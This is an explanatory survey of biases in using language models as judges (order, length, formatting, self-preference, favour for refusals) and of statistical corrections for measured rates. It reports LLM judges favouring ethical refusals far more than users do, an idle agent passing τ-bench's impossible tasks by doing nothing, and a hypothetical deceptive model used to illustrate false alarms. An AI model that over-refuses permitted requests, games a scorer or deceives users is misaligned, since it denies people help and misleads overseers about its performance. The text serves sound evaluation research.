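Order preference is the easiest to test. The evaluator shows the judge the same two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. If the judge picks the first slot both times, it has chosen a different answer each time, and at least one of those verdicts is wrong. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 judges this way in more than 150,000 comparisons. It separately measured how often a judge repeats its verdict on an unchanged prompt, how often it picks the same answer after the swap, and which slot it favors. Order bias varied between judges and tasks and depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers.

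The newest judges show little preference for answer order on a varied set of user questions. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) counted the verdicts that changed when they swapped the answers and subtracted those that changed when they resent the same prompt. The difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five judges from 2026, compared with 21 and 37 for two judges from 2024.

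Order had a much larger effect in a study of very similar answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges choose between summaries of the same news article that were equally long and almost paraphrases of each other. The judges picked the same slot in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, they favored the slot next to the article, so the same judge could favor the first summary in one layout and the second in another. Zarei and colleagues think that judges fall back on position when they can't find a difference in quality. Their judges were also older than the 2026 ones that Lukassen and colleagues tested, so the similarity of the summaries may not fully explain the larger effect.

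Evaluators can't assume that judge models from the same family have similar position biases. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first slot's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and by 12.5 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs of summaries and the first slot in both orders for only one.

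Showing the judge two identical answers can fail to reveal position bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a later paper with the same short title), ran this test on five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no preference for either slot. The judges could declare a tie, so a judge that recognized the answers as identical did not have to choose by position.

Noise can cause some reversals. If a judge picks a certain answer with probability *p* regardless of its place, and decides independently each time, it names different winners in the two orders with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found reversals in 55.4% of pairs across four families of open models, and in 78.8% for Gemma 2. Both rates are higher than noise alone would produce, so the order must have influenced those judges' choices.

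The usual remedy is to run both orders. This stops the bias from favoring either model, but it does not recover the lost information. If the judge follows position on a share *f* of pairs and would otherwise prefer model A at a rate *w*, then A's win rate over both orders is

$$W = (1-f)\,w + \frac{f}{2}$$

With *f* at 50%, a true win rate of 70% shrinks to 60%. (A later section covers a first-place advantage of 8.6 points.)

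Many evaluators record a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. Soumik found that this raised all five judges' agreement with people on ordinary chat questions by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. It lowered their agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks more appealing, because a tie is never the right verdict on that test.

Reducing the disagreements first works better. When Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step and score five criteria before each verdict, the share of chat questions that ended in a tie after swapping fell from 32.8% to 12.5%. Zarei and colleagues cut order disagreements by 44% to 65% by letting the judge answer "equal" and making it consider each criterion separately. Telling a judge to ignore the order is not enough. Lukassen and colleagues told eight typed decision models, which return a probability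 for each option instead of text, to do this, and all eight still had an order bias. For such models, averaging the probabilities from both orders removes the bias without creating ties.

### Padding, formatting and tone

When Zarei and colleagues let models write summaries without enforcing a length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then had software count the words and send back each draft that missed its target. The lengths were then nearly equal, and the longer summary won 57%. The drop doesn't prove the judges were biased, because 14 extra words in a short summary can hold a useful fact.

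Soumik separated length from content with two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, a model expanded an answer to almost three times its length without adding facts. In the second, code cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. Each of the five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of these pairs, but they disagreed about the padded answers. Soumik also gave them pairs that presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, bold type and lists. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so an indifferent judge scores 0.

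| Judge | Padded over short | Markdown over plain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Average | +0.18 | +0.53 |

Claude Sonnet 4's score for padding comes from a net six pairs out of 50 and could be chance, but newer judges do seem to mark answers down for padding. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the standard test pads only the worse answer, so a judge that marks down padding gets a perfect score. When they padded the better answer in 500 pairs instead, all five 2026 judges switched to the worse one often enough to count as biased. This may not be bias, though, because both answers in each pair reached the correct result and differed mainly in clarity, so padding the clearer one may have made it the worse answer.

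The preference for markdown is easier to call a bias, because Soumik compared it with human choices. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other judges 73% to 97%. With so few people and pairs, the gap is convincing for the judges near 97% but less so for those near 73%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Since the preference is still large in both models, removing the markdown from all answers before judging is a better remedy, unless the evaluator also wants to measure formatting.

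Tone can matter even more than layout. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models had this bias too. But an emotional rewrite can also make an explanation less clear, so some of the drop may have been justified, and no human readers checked how much.

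### How length-controlled win rates work

Padding tests reveal a judge's preference for length but don't correct a leaderboard for it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

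The first step is to fit a regression to the judge's verdicts. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that the model beats the baseline on instruction *x* is

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta + \varphi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here *θ* is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, *γ* is the difficulty of the instruction, and *ψ* lets the effect of that difficulty vary by model. In the middle term, which deals with length, *Δ* is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of such differences, and *φ* is the strength of the link between length and winning for this model. The tanh function levels off, so another hundred words count for less when one answer is already much longer than the other.

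The second step is to set *Δ* to zero, predict the result for every instruction, and average the predictions. Suppose *θ* is −0.4, *φ* is 0.8, and difficulty has no effect. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term adds about 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is 55%. At equal length the chance is 40%, so the model's lead came from its longer answers.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. Without it, the baseline model beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time when Dubois and colleagues asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when they asked it to be concise. With the correction, these rates were 51.6% and 41.9%. An older version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98,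 although the evidence for that improvement was fairly weak (p = 0.07).

### When length is part of quality

The concise answers still scored 41.9% after the correction, not 50%. Some length bias may have remained, or the short answers may have left out something useful. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations because its only measure of content is the verdicts themselves. If a model writes more when it has more useful content to add, its longer answers win more often for good reason, but *φ* absorbs that advantage and the second step removes it.

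In an extreme case, a developer could cut off a model's answers to questions it handles badly, so that short length and poor quality coincided perfectly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and restore the lost points. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues penalize large values of *φ* during fitting, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's strength before attributing them to length.

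Whether to correct for length depends on what the score should measure. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides a win rate into desirability, which is independent of length and covers properties such as correctness, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. It finds that length affects verdicts through information mass. Someone who wants a thorough legal memo would not want to remove that effect. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 legal tasks with scoring guides written by legal experts. The guides award points for structure and style as well as substance and deduct points for irrelevant material, so an extra page can raise or lower the score, depending on what it contains.

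People also reward length, sometimes more than judges do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, analyzed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Answers one standard deviation longer won about 11 percentage points more often with users, 6 points more often with GPT-4o as the judge and 14 with Llama 3 70B. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges gave longer texts higher ratings, but this link practically disappeared once the analysis included human ratings of the same texts. If the aim is to predict human preferences, removing the whole effect of length would overcorrect in both cases.

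For a task with a natural length limit, such as a 100-word summary, enforcing the limit when the models write is safer than adjusting the scores for length afterwards. For open-ended questions, publishing both raw and length-adjusted win rates lets readers see how much a model's rank depends on length.

### Does a judge favor its own work?

A judge that rates its own answers above other models' may be biased, or its answers may be better. Comparing the ratings can't separate bias from quality, so an estimate of bias based only on that comparison can be very wrong.

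Awuni and colleagues demonstrated this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from all four, in both orders. No judge evaluated its own answers, only those of a smaller or larger relative. The researchers treated the average support that judge *j* gives to family *c* as

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where *a* is the judge's general leniency, *b* is the quality of the family's answers and *γ* is any extra support from this particular judge. Favoritism is a positive *γ* when judge and family match. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support and other families' answers 46%, which looks like a bias of 16 points. But this difference includes *b*, and the other three judges also liked Qwen's answers, giving them 54%. The extra support from the Qwen judge was therefore about 8 points.

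| Family | Its judge's support for it, minus that judge's support for other families | Its judge's support for it, minus other judges' support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 16 points | 8 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 6 points | 3 points |
| Gemma 2 | 6 points | 8 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 0 points | 8 points |

The naive comparison in the middle column exaggerates the bias of the strongest family and hides the bias of the weakest. In the corrected comparison, all four judges favored models from their own family, by 6.7 points on average. Adding human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons did not weaken the effect, though the two human raters agreed only moderately. Familiarity may explain part of the bias, since judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per token as text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, but this doesn't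 prove that predictability caused the bias.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found the opposite. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After the analysis accounted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference among eight judges was 0.003 points.

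The study had excluded two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, that gave nearly everything the same ratings. With them included, the estimated self-preference was 0.18 points and statistically significant. But such judges can appear to favor themselves when they don't. If a judge's own selections are below average, its usual rating is higher than the analysis predicts, and the difference is counted as favoritism. A second analysis kept all ten judges, let the effect differ between them, and found no significant self-preference on average. The effect varied widely between judges, however, so some may still favor their own work even though the average is near zero.

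Awuni and colleagues' judges read full answers, which can show a model family's habits of wording. The story selections contained only sentences that none of the ten models had written, so the judges had no familiar wording to favor. A bias toward familiar wording would explain both results. This explanation is plausible but untested, because one study also used pairwise comparisons by older models, while the other used individual ratings by newer ones.

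Other designs can make the distinction on ordinary text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes questions that the judge got wrong and checks whether the judge prefers its own wrong answer more often than it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. According to *Self- and Other-Labels*, this baseline attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty about hard questions. *Play Favorites* used human ratings as the measure of quality and still found that judges favored their own model family.

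Merely naming the author affects a judge's ratings. *Self- and Other-Labels* tested true and false authorship labels on selections that a judge had rated about equally. The label "your own selection" raised the rating by 0.43 points on average compared with "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed a difference in this direction.

Evaluators can remove authorship labels and, where possible, use a judge from a model family with no candidates in the comparison. If every available judge shares a family with a candidate, a panel with one judge per family spreads the advantage. In Awuni and colleagues' data, panels without this balance gave a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

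### Refusals and self-descriptions

Some judge preferences matter most when researchers study a model's safety or character. Pasch used a trained classifier to find refusals in the Chatbot Arena data, separating ethical ones ("this may be harmful") from technical ones ("I don't have real-time data"). Ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons when users judged, 31% when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama 3 70B judged. Users declare ties much more often than these models do, which exaggerates the contrast, so the table counts only comparisons with a winner.

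| Type of reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The judges rate technical refusals much as users do, but they are more than twice as favorable as users to ethical refusals. A general dislike of unhelpful replies can't explain this pattern. Pasch suspects that safety training taught the judges to approve of ethical refusals, though the data can't establish the cause. Pasch takes no position on whether the judges or the users are right, and a user who asks for something dangerous is hardly neutral about being refused.

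The effect on a general leaderboard is small, because ethical refusals made up less than 3% of replies. On a test of sensitive requests where a model refuses a third of the time, a 24-point difference on the refusals would shift its overall win rate by about eight points. A researcher could then mistake the judge's bias toward refusals for evidence that users prefer a cautious model.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a possible problem with using LLMs to judge character. Twenty-five models answered a questionnaire about their own tendencies, and people and three LLM judges rated samples of the models' replies. On responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings.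 A researcher who checked the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have thought it worked fairly well.

Length and formatting did not explain the link, and no judge rated models from its own developer. But the pattern appeared on only one of five traits, and with 25 models the difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04), even without correcting for testing several traits. Contreras calls it suggestive. The evidence is clearer for verbosity. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges seem to have rated the length of the replies, while people also responded to something else.

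### Why a panel keeps the biases its members share

Evaluators often combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. Suppose each judge's error consists of a part *s* that all the judges share and a part *u* of its own. The average error of *K* judges is

$$s + \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_K}{K}$$

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but *s* stays the same. Averaging the five judges in Soumik's table, for example, brings the length bias down to 0.18, because some judges favor padding and others don't. The markdown bias stays at 0.53, because all five favor markdown. A majority vote could increase the markdown bias, since the four judges that strongly prefer it would outvote GPT-4o almost every time.

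Correlated errors also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*, then *K* judges are worth about

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

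Using different kinds of judges is of limited help because their errors can be related. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the judges received the same prompt. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, typed decision models and ordinary language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95.

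A bias shared by every judge on a panel won't show up as disagreement between them. Human ratings of a sample can reveal it, provided the sample includes pairs of answers that differ in the suspected feature. If every answer in the sample uses markdown, the judges and the people may agree perfectly, and the judges' preference for markdown will go unnoticed.

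## False alarms, missed cases and how to correct a measured rate

Evaluators can also use human ratings of a sample to correct a published rate, such as the share of replies that deceive the user or the share of answers that are right. The correction depends on how often the scoring tool raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real case.

### How false alarms swamp a rare behavior

Suppose a model deceives the user in 0.5% of its replies, and an evaluator uses a classifier to detect the deception. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of deceptive replies it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of honest replies it leaves unflagged, is 98%. Out of 10,000 replies, 50 are deceptive, and the classifier flags 45 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,950 honest replies, which adds 199. The evaluator therefore reports a rate of 2.44%, almost five times the true rate, and about four in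 five flags are false.

If *θ* is the true rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the measured rate is

$$r = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

The same formula can be written as a floor plus a slope:

$$r = (1-Sp) + J\theta, \qquad J = Se + Sp - 1$$

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for one that flags true cases and non-cases at the same rate. In the example, the floor is 2% and *J* is 0.88.

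A model that never deceives anyone would score 2% with this classifier. If the model's style causes more false alarms, perhaps because it often explains why it won't lie, the classifier's specificity might drop to 97%, which would raise the model's score to 3%. That model would then look worse than the one that does deceive people.

The floor also makes progress look smaller than it is. If training cut the deception rate from 4% to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall from 5.5% to 2.4%, so a reduction of almost 90% would look like one of 56%. The share of flags that are false alarms would rise from 35% to 82%.

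In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues (2021) tried several ways of making a language model less toxic and scored the results with an automatic classifier. After the strongest interventions, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained, many of which were false positives. Lowering the automatic score also made the models worse at handling text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects.

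### Judges that accept wrong work

When the score is a success rate, the floor is the share of wrong work that the judge accepts, which can be very high. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models.

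Most judges recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. AICET's project web page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, applies the 25% figure to all 14 judges, but Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback. It also recognized the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

A judge that accepted exactly 96% of valid feedback and rejected 25% of invalid feedback would give a score of 75% to a model whose feedback was always invalid and 96% to one whose feedback was always valid. Scores would span only 21 points, so an improvement from 90% to 95% valid feedback would raise the score by about one point.

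Overall agreement with people, the usual check on a judge, does not reveal this weakness. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, the judge in this example would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, slightly less than the 92.5% for a judge that approved everything without reading it.

Voting helped only a little. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A rule that rejected feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. No voting rule could have caught much more without rejecting more valid feedback, because more than a quarter of the invalid feedback drew no objection from any judge.

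### An agent that scores 38% by doing nothing

Scoring by code can have a high floor too. The benchmark τ-bench tests agents, models that act through software tools, on customer service for an airline and a retailer. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that nobody is allowed to change, and the agent should leave the booking alone. The scorer checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes all of these impossible tasks. It scores 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where a working agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

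The idle agent compares even better when the benchmark requires consistent success. The leaderboard on *τ-bench*'s GitHub page gives a GPT-4o agent 42% on the airline tasks for a single attempt, but 20% when it must succeed on all four attempts. The idle agent would still get 38%, because doing nothing has the same result every time.

Subtracting 38 points from every score would not solve the problem. An agent that tries to help can fail an impossible task by changing the booking, so an agent that scores 35% may have solved many of the possible tasks and broken the rules on the impossible ones. Separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would show whether it had.

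The maintainers have since revised the benchmark, but it's not clear that they have closed this loophole. According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, the March 2026 version, τ³-bench, has corrected task sets, and the original is still online but marked as outdated. Future AGI counts more than 75 task fixes, including the removal of wrong expected actions and impossible constraints. In *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton leaderboard lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks and offers the other 26 as a cleaner subset. According to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the reasons for dropping tasks include wrong answer keys and keys that contradict the airline's policy.

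None of these descriptions mentions that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. Impossible tasks are a fair test of whether an agent follows the rules, so an idle agent will still pass them in any version that checks only the database. Anyone who quotes a τ-bench score can show whether that version has this problem by running an idle agent on it and publishing that score too.

Zhu and colleagues found another source of false positives in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. One kind of attack uses a `SLEEP` command to make the database pause. The scorer counted the attack as successful whenever the command appeared in the database's log, even if it never ran. This inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

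### Working backward to the true rate

If the evaluator knows the tool's sensitivity and specificity, solving the formula for *θ* gives the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the deception classifier, this is (0.0244 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of outputs that both people and the judge have labeled.

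The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, because the calibration set is finite and because dividing by *J* magnifies every error. With *n* outputs scored by the judge, and *m*₀ innocent and *m*₁ true cases in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

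Suppose the calibration set for the deception classifier has 500 honest and 100 deceptive replies. The raw rate of 2.44% has a 95% margin of error of 0.3 points, but the corrected rate of 0.5% has a margin of 1.4 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 0% to about 1.9%, and the evaluator can't tell whether the model deceives people at all. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because 500 honest replies are only enough to estimate it to within about 1.2 points, more than twice the rate the evaluator wants to measure.

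The corrected interval is wider than the raw one, but still more reliable. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. At most true rates, the 95% intervals around its raw scores almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Since the correction needs human labels anyway, evaluators might do better to label a random sample by hand and not use a judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels alone. The deception classifier meets it only when the true rate is between about 3% and 88%, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of replies. A rate of 0.5% is far outside that range. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval,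 even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to do so.

Jain and colleagues applied the same measured-rate formula to all 14 judges at once. They treated the quality of each model's feedback and the error rates of each judge as unknowns and looked for the values that best fitted all the verdicts, with the expert labels as an anchor. Without any expert labels, the estimates were off by as much as 15.8 points. With labels for five of the six models, the estimate for the remaining one was off by about 1.2 points. However, five of the six models had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback, so guessing that the remaining model matched the average of the others would have been off by only 2.3 points on average.

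### Adding the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels in a different way. It takes the judge's average over all outputs and adds the judge's average error on the outputs that people have labeled:

$$\hat\theta = \text{judge's average on all outputs} + \text{average of (human label} - \text{judge's label)}$$

Suppose a judge marks 82% of 10,000 answers as correct. People and the judge then both score another 500 answers of the same kind. People accept 380 (76%) and the judge accepts 420 (84%), so the judge's rate is 8 points too high on this sample. Subtracting 8 points from the original 82% gives a corrected estimate of 74%.

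This is lower than the 76% from the human labels because the 500 answers seem to have been slightly easier than the larger set. The judge accepted 84% of them but only 82% of the larger set, and the method uses this difference to adjust the human figure. The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual answers. In the table, the judge wrongly accepts 50 of the 500 answers and wrongly rejects 10.

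| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 82% | ±0.8 points |
| People alone | 76% | ±3.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 72% | ±5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 74% | ±3.0 points |
| PPI++ | 74.6% | ±2.9 points |

The judge's small margin of error ignores its bias, so it doesn't show how far the estimate may be from the true rate. Prediction-powered inference gives about the same precision as 750 human labels alone would, so using the judge saves about a third of the labeling.

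With a worse judge, the basic method can be less precise than human labels alone. PPI++ prevents this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight *λ*:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labeled}})$$

where *Ȳ* is the average human label and the two *p̂* terms are the judge's averages on the large set and on the labeled set. The weight is about 0.7 in the example. It approaches 0 as the judge gets worse, and the estimate then falls back on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen estimator has no such protection, since its denominator approaches 0 instead.

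### Error rates that differ between models

Labeling outputs from every model is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. The Rogan-Gladen estimator allows this if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that assumption by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, where the true accuracies are known. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large is the judge, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

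| | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was better than Qwen in biology, but the judge's uncorrected scores put it almost 13 points behind, and the shared correction increased the deficit to 33 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a *J* of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but dividing by such a small *J* produced an interval more than 100 points wide. Only PPI++ put Gemma ahead, and it overestimated the lead. The results with a second judge, Gemma 4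 31B, followed much the same pattern.

Fiedler recommends publishing *J* for each model, and the difference between models, before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. A large difference is a clear warning, but the corrected comparison can mislead even when the difference is small. In math, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a statistically significant lead when the models were nearly tied.

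Models differ in style, so unequal error rates are probably common. For example, a judge that scores ethical refusals highly will make different mistakes on a cautious model than on a blunt one. Jain and colleagues' method also relies on the assumption that each judge's error rates are constant across models.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking the assumption. They use a small set of expensive labels to learn which label a given judge score usually corresponds to, optionally accounting for reply length. This works for both graded scores and yes-or-no verdicts. They then collect a few expensive labels for each new model and test whether the average prediction error is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator must recalibrate or decline to publish an absolute score for that model.

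A test of this method used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five model configurations, one of which was instructed to be unhelpful. The calibration carried over to three of the others but overrated the unhelpful one by 0.31 on average, an error the audit detected. Across all settings, the method ranked pairs of configurations correctly 94% of the time.

However, the expensive labels came from GPT-5, not from people. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap judge can be calibrated to predict a stronger model's scores. The audit would miss any bias the two models share. It also tests only the average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing separate score ranges when this matters, which takes more labels.

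### Labels from another distribution

Even for a single model, the labeled outputs may differ from the ones the evaluator wants to score. The judge from the earlier example accepts 97% of correct answers and rejects 58% of wrong ones. If those rates hold on a harder batch of questions, where the model's true accuracy is only 50%, the judge will accept about 70% of the answers. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old average error of 8 points and gets 62%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gets 50% because it uses separate error rates for correct and wrong answers.

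Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator because calibration sets often stay fixed while the test data change. Fiedler prefers PPI++ with fresh labels for each model. The two recommendations rest on different assumptions about what stays constant. If only the share of correct answers changes, evaluators can still use the older labels, but if the judge's error rates also change, they need new ones.

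The people who provide the labels can also be unrepresentative. For example, young crowdworkers might rate the safety of a health chatbot whose users are mostly older, and some of them might skip the most disturbing conversations. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine two corrections for this. A prediction model *μ̂* estimates how a person with given characteristics would rate a given reply, using the ratings of an LLM judge that plays such a person as one of its inputs. A set of weights *α̂* makes the labeled sample resemble the target population. The estimate is

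$$\hat\theta = \text{average of } \hat\mu \text{ over the target} + \text{average of } \hat\alpha\,(Y - \hat\mu) \text{ over the labeled sample}$$

where *Y* is the human rating. The first term corresponds to the judge's average in prediction-powered inference and the second to its average error, but the errors now count for more when they come from raters and replies that the sample underrepresents. Statisticians call such a method doubly robust because good predictions can make up for mediocre weights, and the reverse.

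Guerdan and colleagues tested their method on two partly simulated datasets, PRISM and DICES. Its 95% intervals, which should contain the true average 95% of the time, did so 93% of the time on PRISM and 86% on DICES. The intervals from PPI++ almost never did. PRISM is the weaker evidence because GPT-5 supplied its "human" ratings. DICES has real human ratings, but the researchers created the mismatch between the populations themselves.

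The method works only if people with the same recorded characteristics rate the same reply alike in both populations. If patients judge a health chatbot differently from healthy people, and nobody recorded who was ill, the weights can't correct for the difference. They also can't correct for groups that are entirely missing from the labeled sample.

### Too few true cases

All of these methods are less reliable when the behavior is rare. A random sample of 500 replies from the deceptive model would contain two or three deceptive ones on average, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. Evaluators can collect known examples from elsewhere, but the classifier's sensitivity may be higher or lower on those.

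Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to make better use of a small number of human labels. They estimate the failure rate together with the judge's error rates, and use the labels to limit how good or bad the judge can plausibly be. This rules out implausible combinations of rates that would otherwise fit the data. They accept some possible bias from these limits in return for less variance. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with standard methods, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered it by up to about 30%.

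Their analysis also shows that the false-alarm rate needs the most care when the true rate, *θ*, is low. If an evaluator fixes the judge's error rates in advance, a small error in the false-alarm rate biases the estimate (1 − *θ*)/*θ* times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. At a true rate of 0.5%, this factor is 199. The bias doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so a guess about the false-alarm rate that is acceptable for a small pilot can spoil a large study. Evaluators can measure this rate directly by running the judge on material with nothing to find, as a later section describes.

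For a very rare behavior, a classifier is often more useful for finding cases than for estimating their frequency. In the opening example, people could read all 244 flagged replies and find the 45 deceptive ones. They could then read a random 1,000 of the 9,756 unflagged replies. If they found no deception there, the classifier would probably have missed no more than about 29 cases, and the true rate would be between 0.45% and about 0.74%. Labeling the same number of replies (1,244) from a random sample would turn up about six deceptive ones, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.2% to 1.1%.

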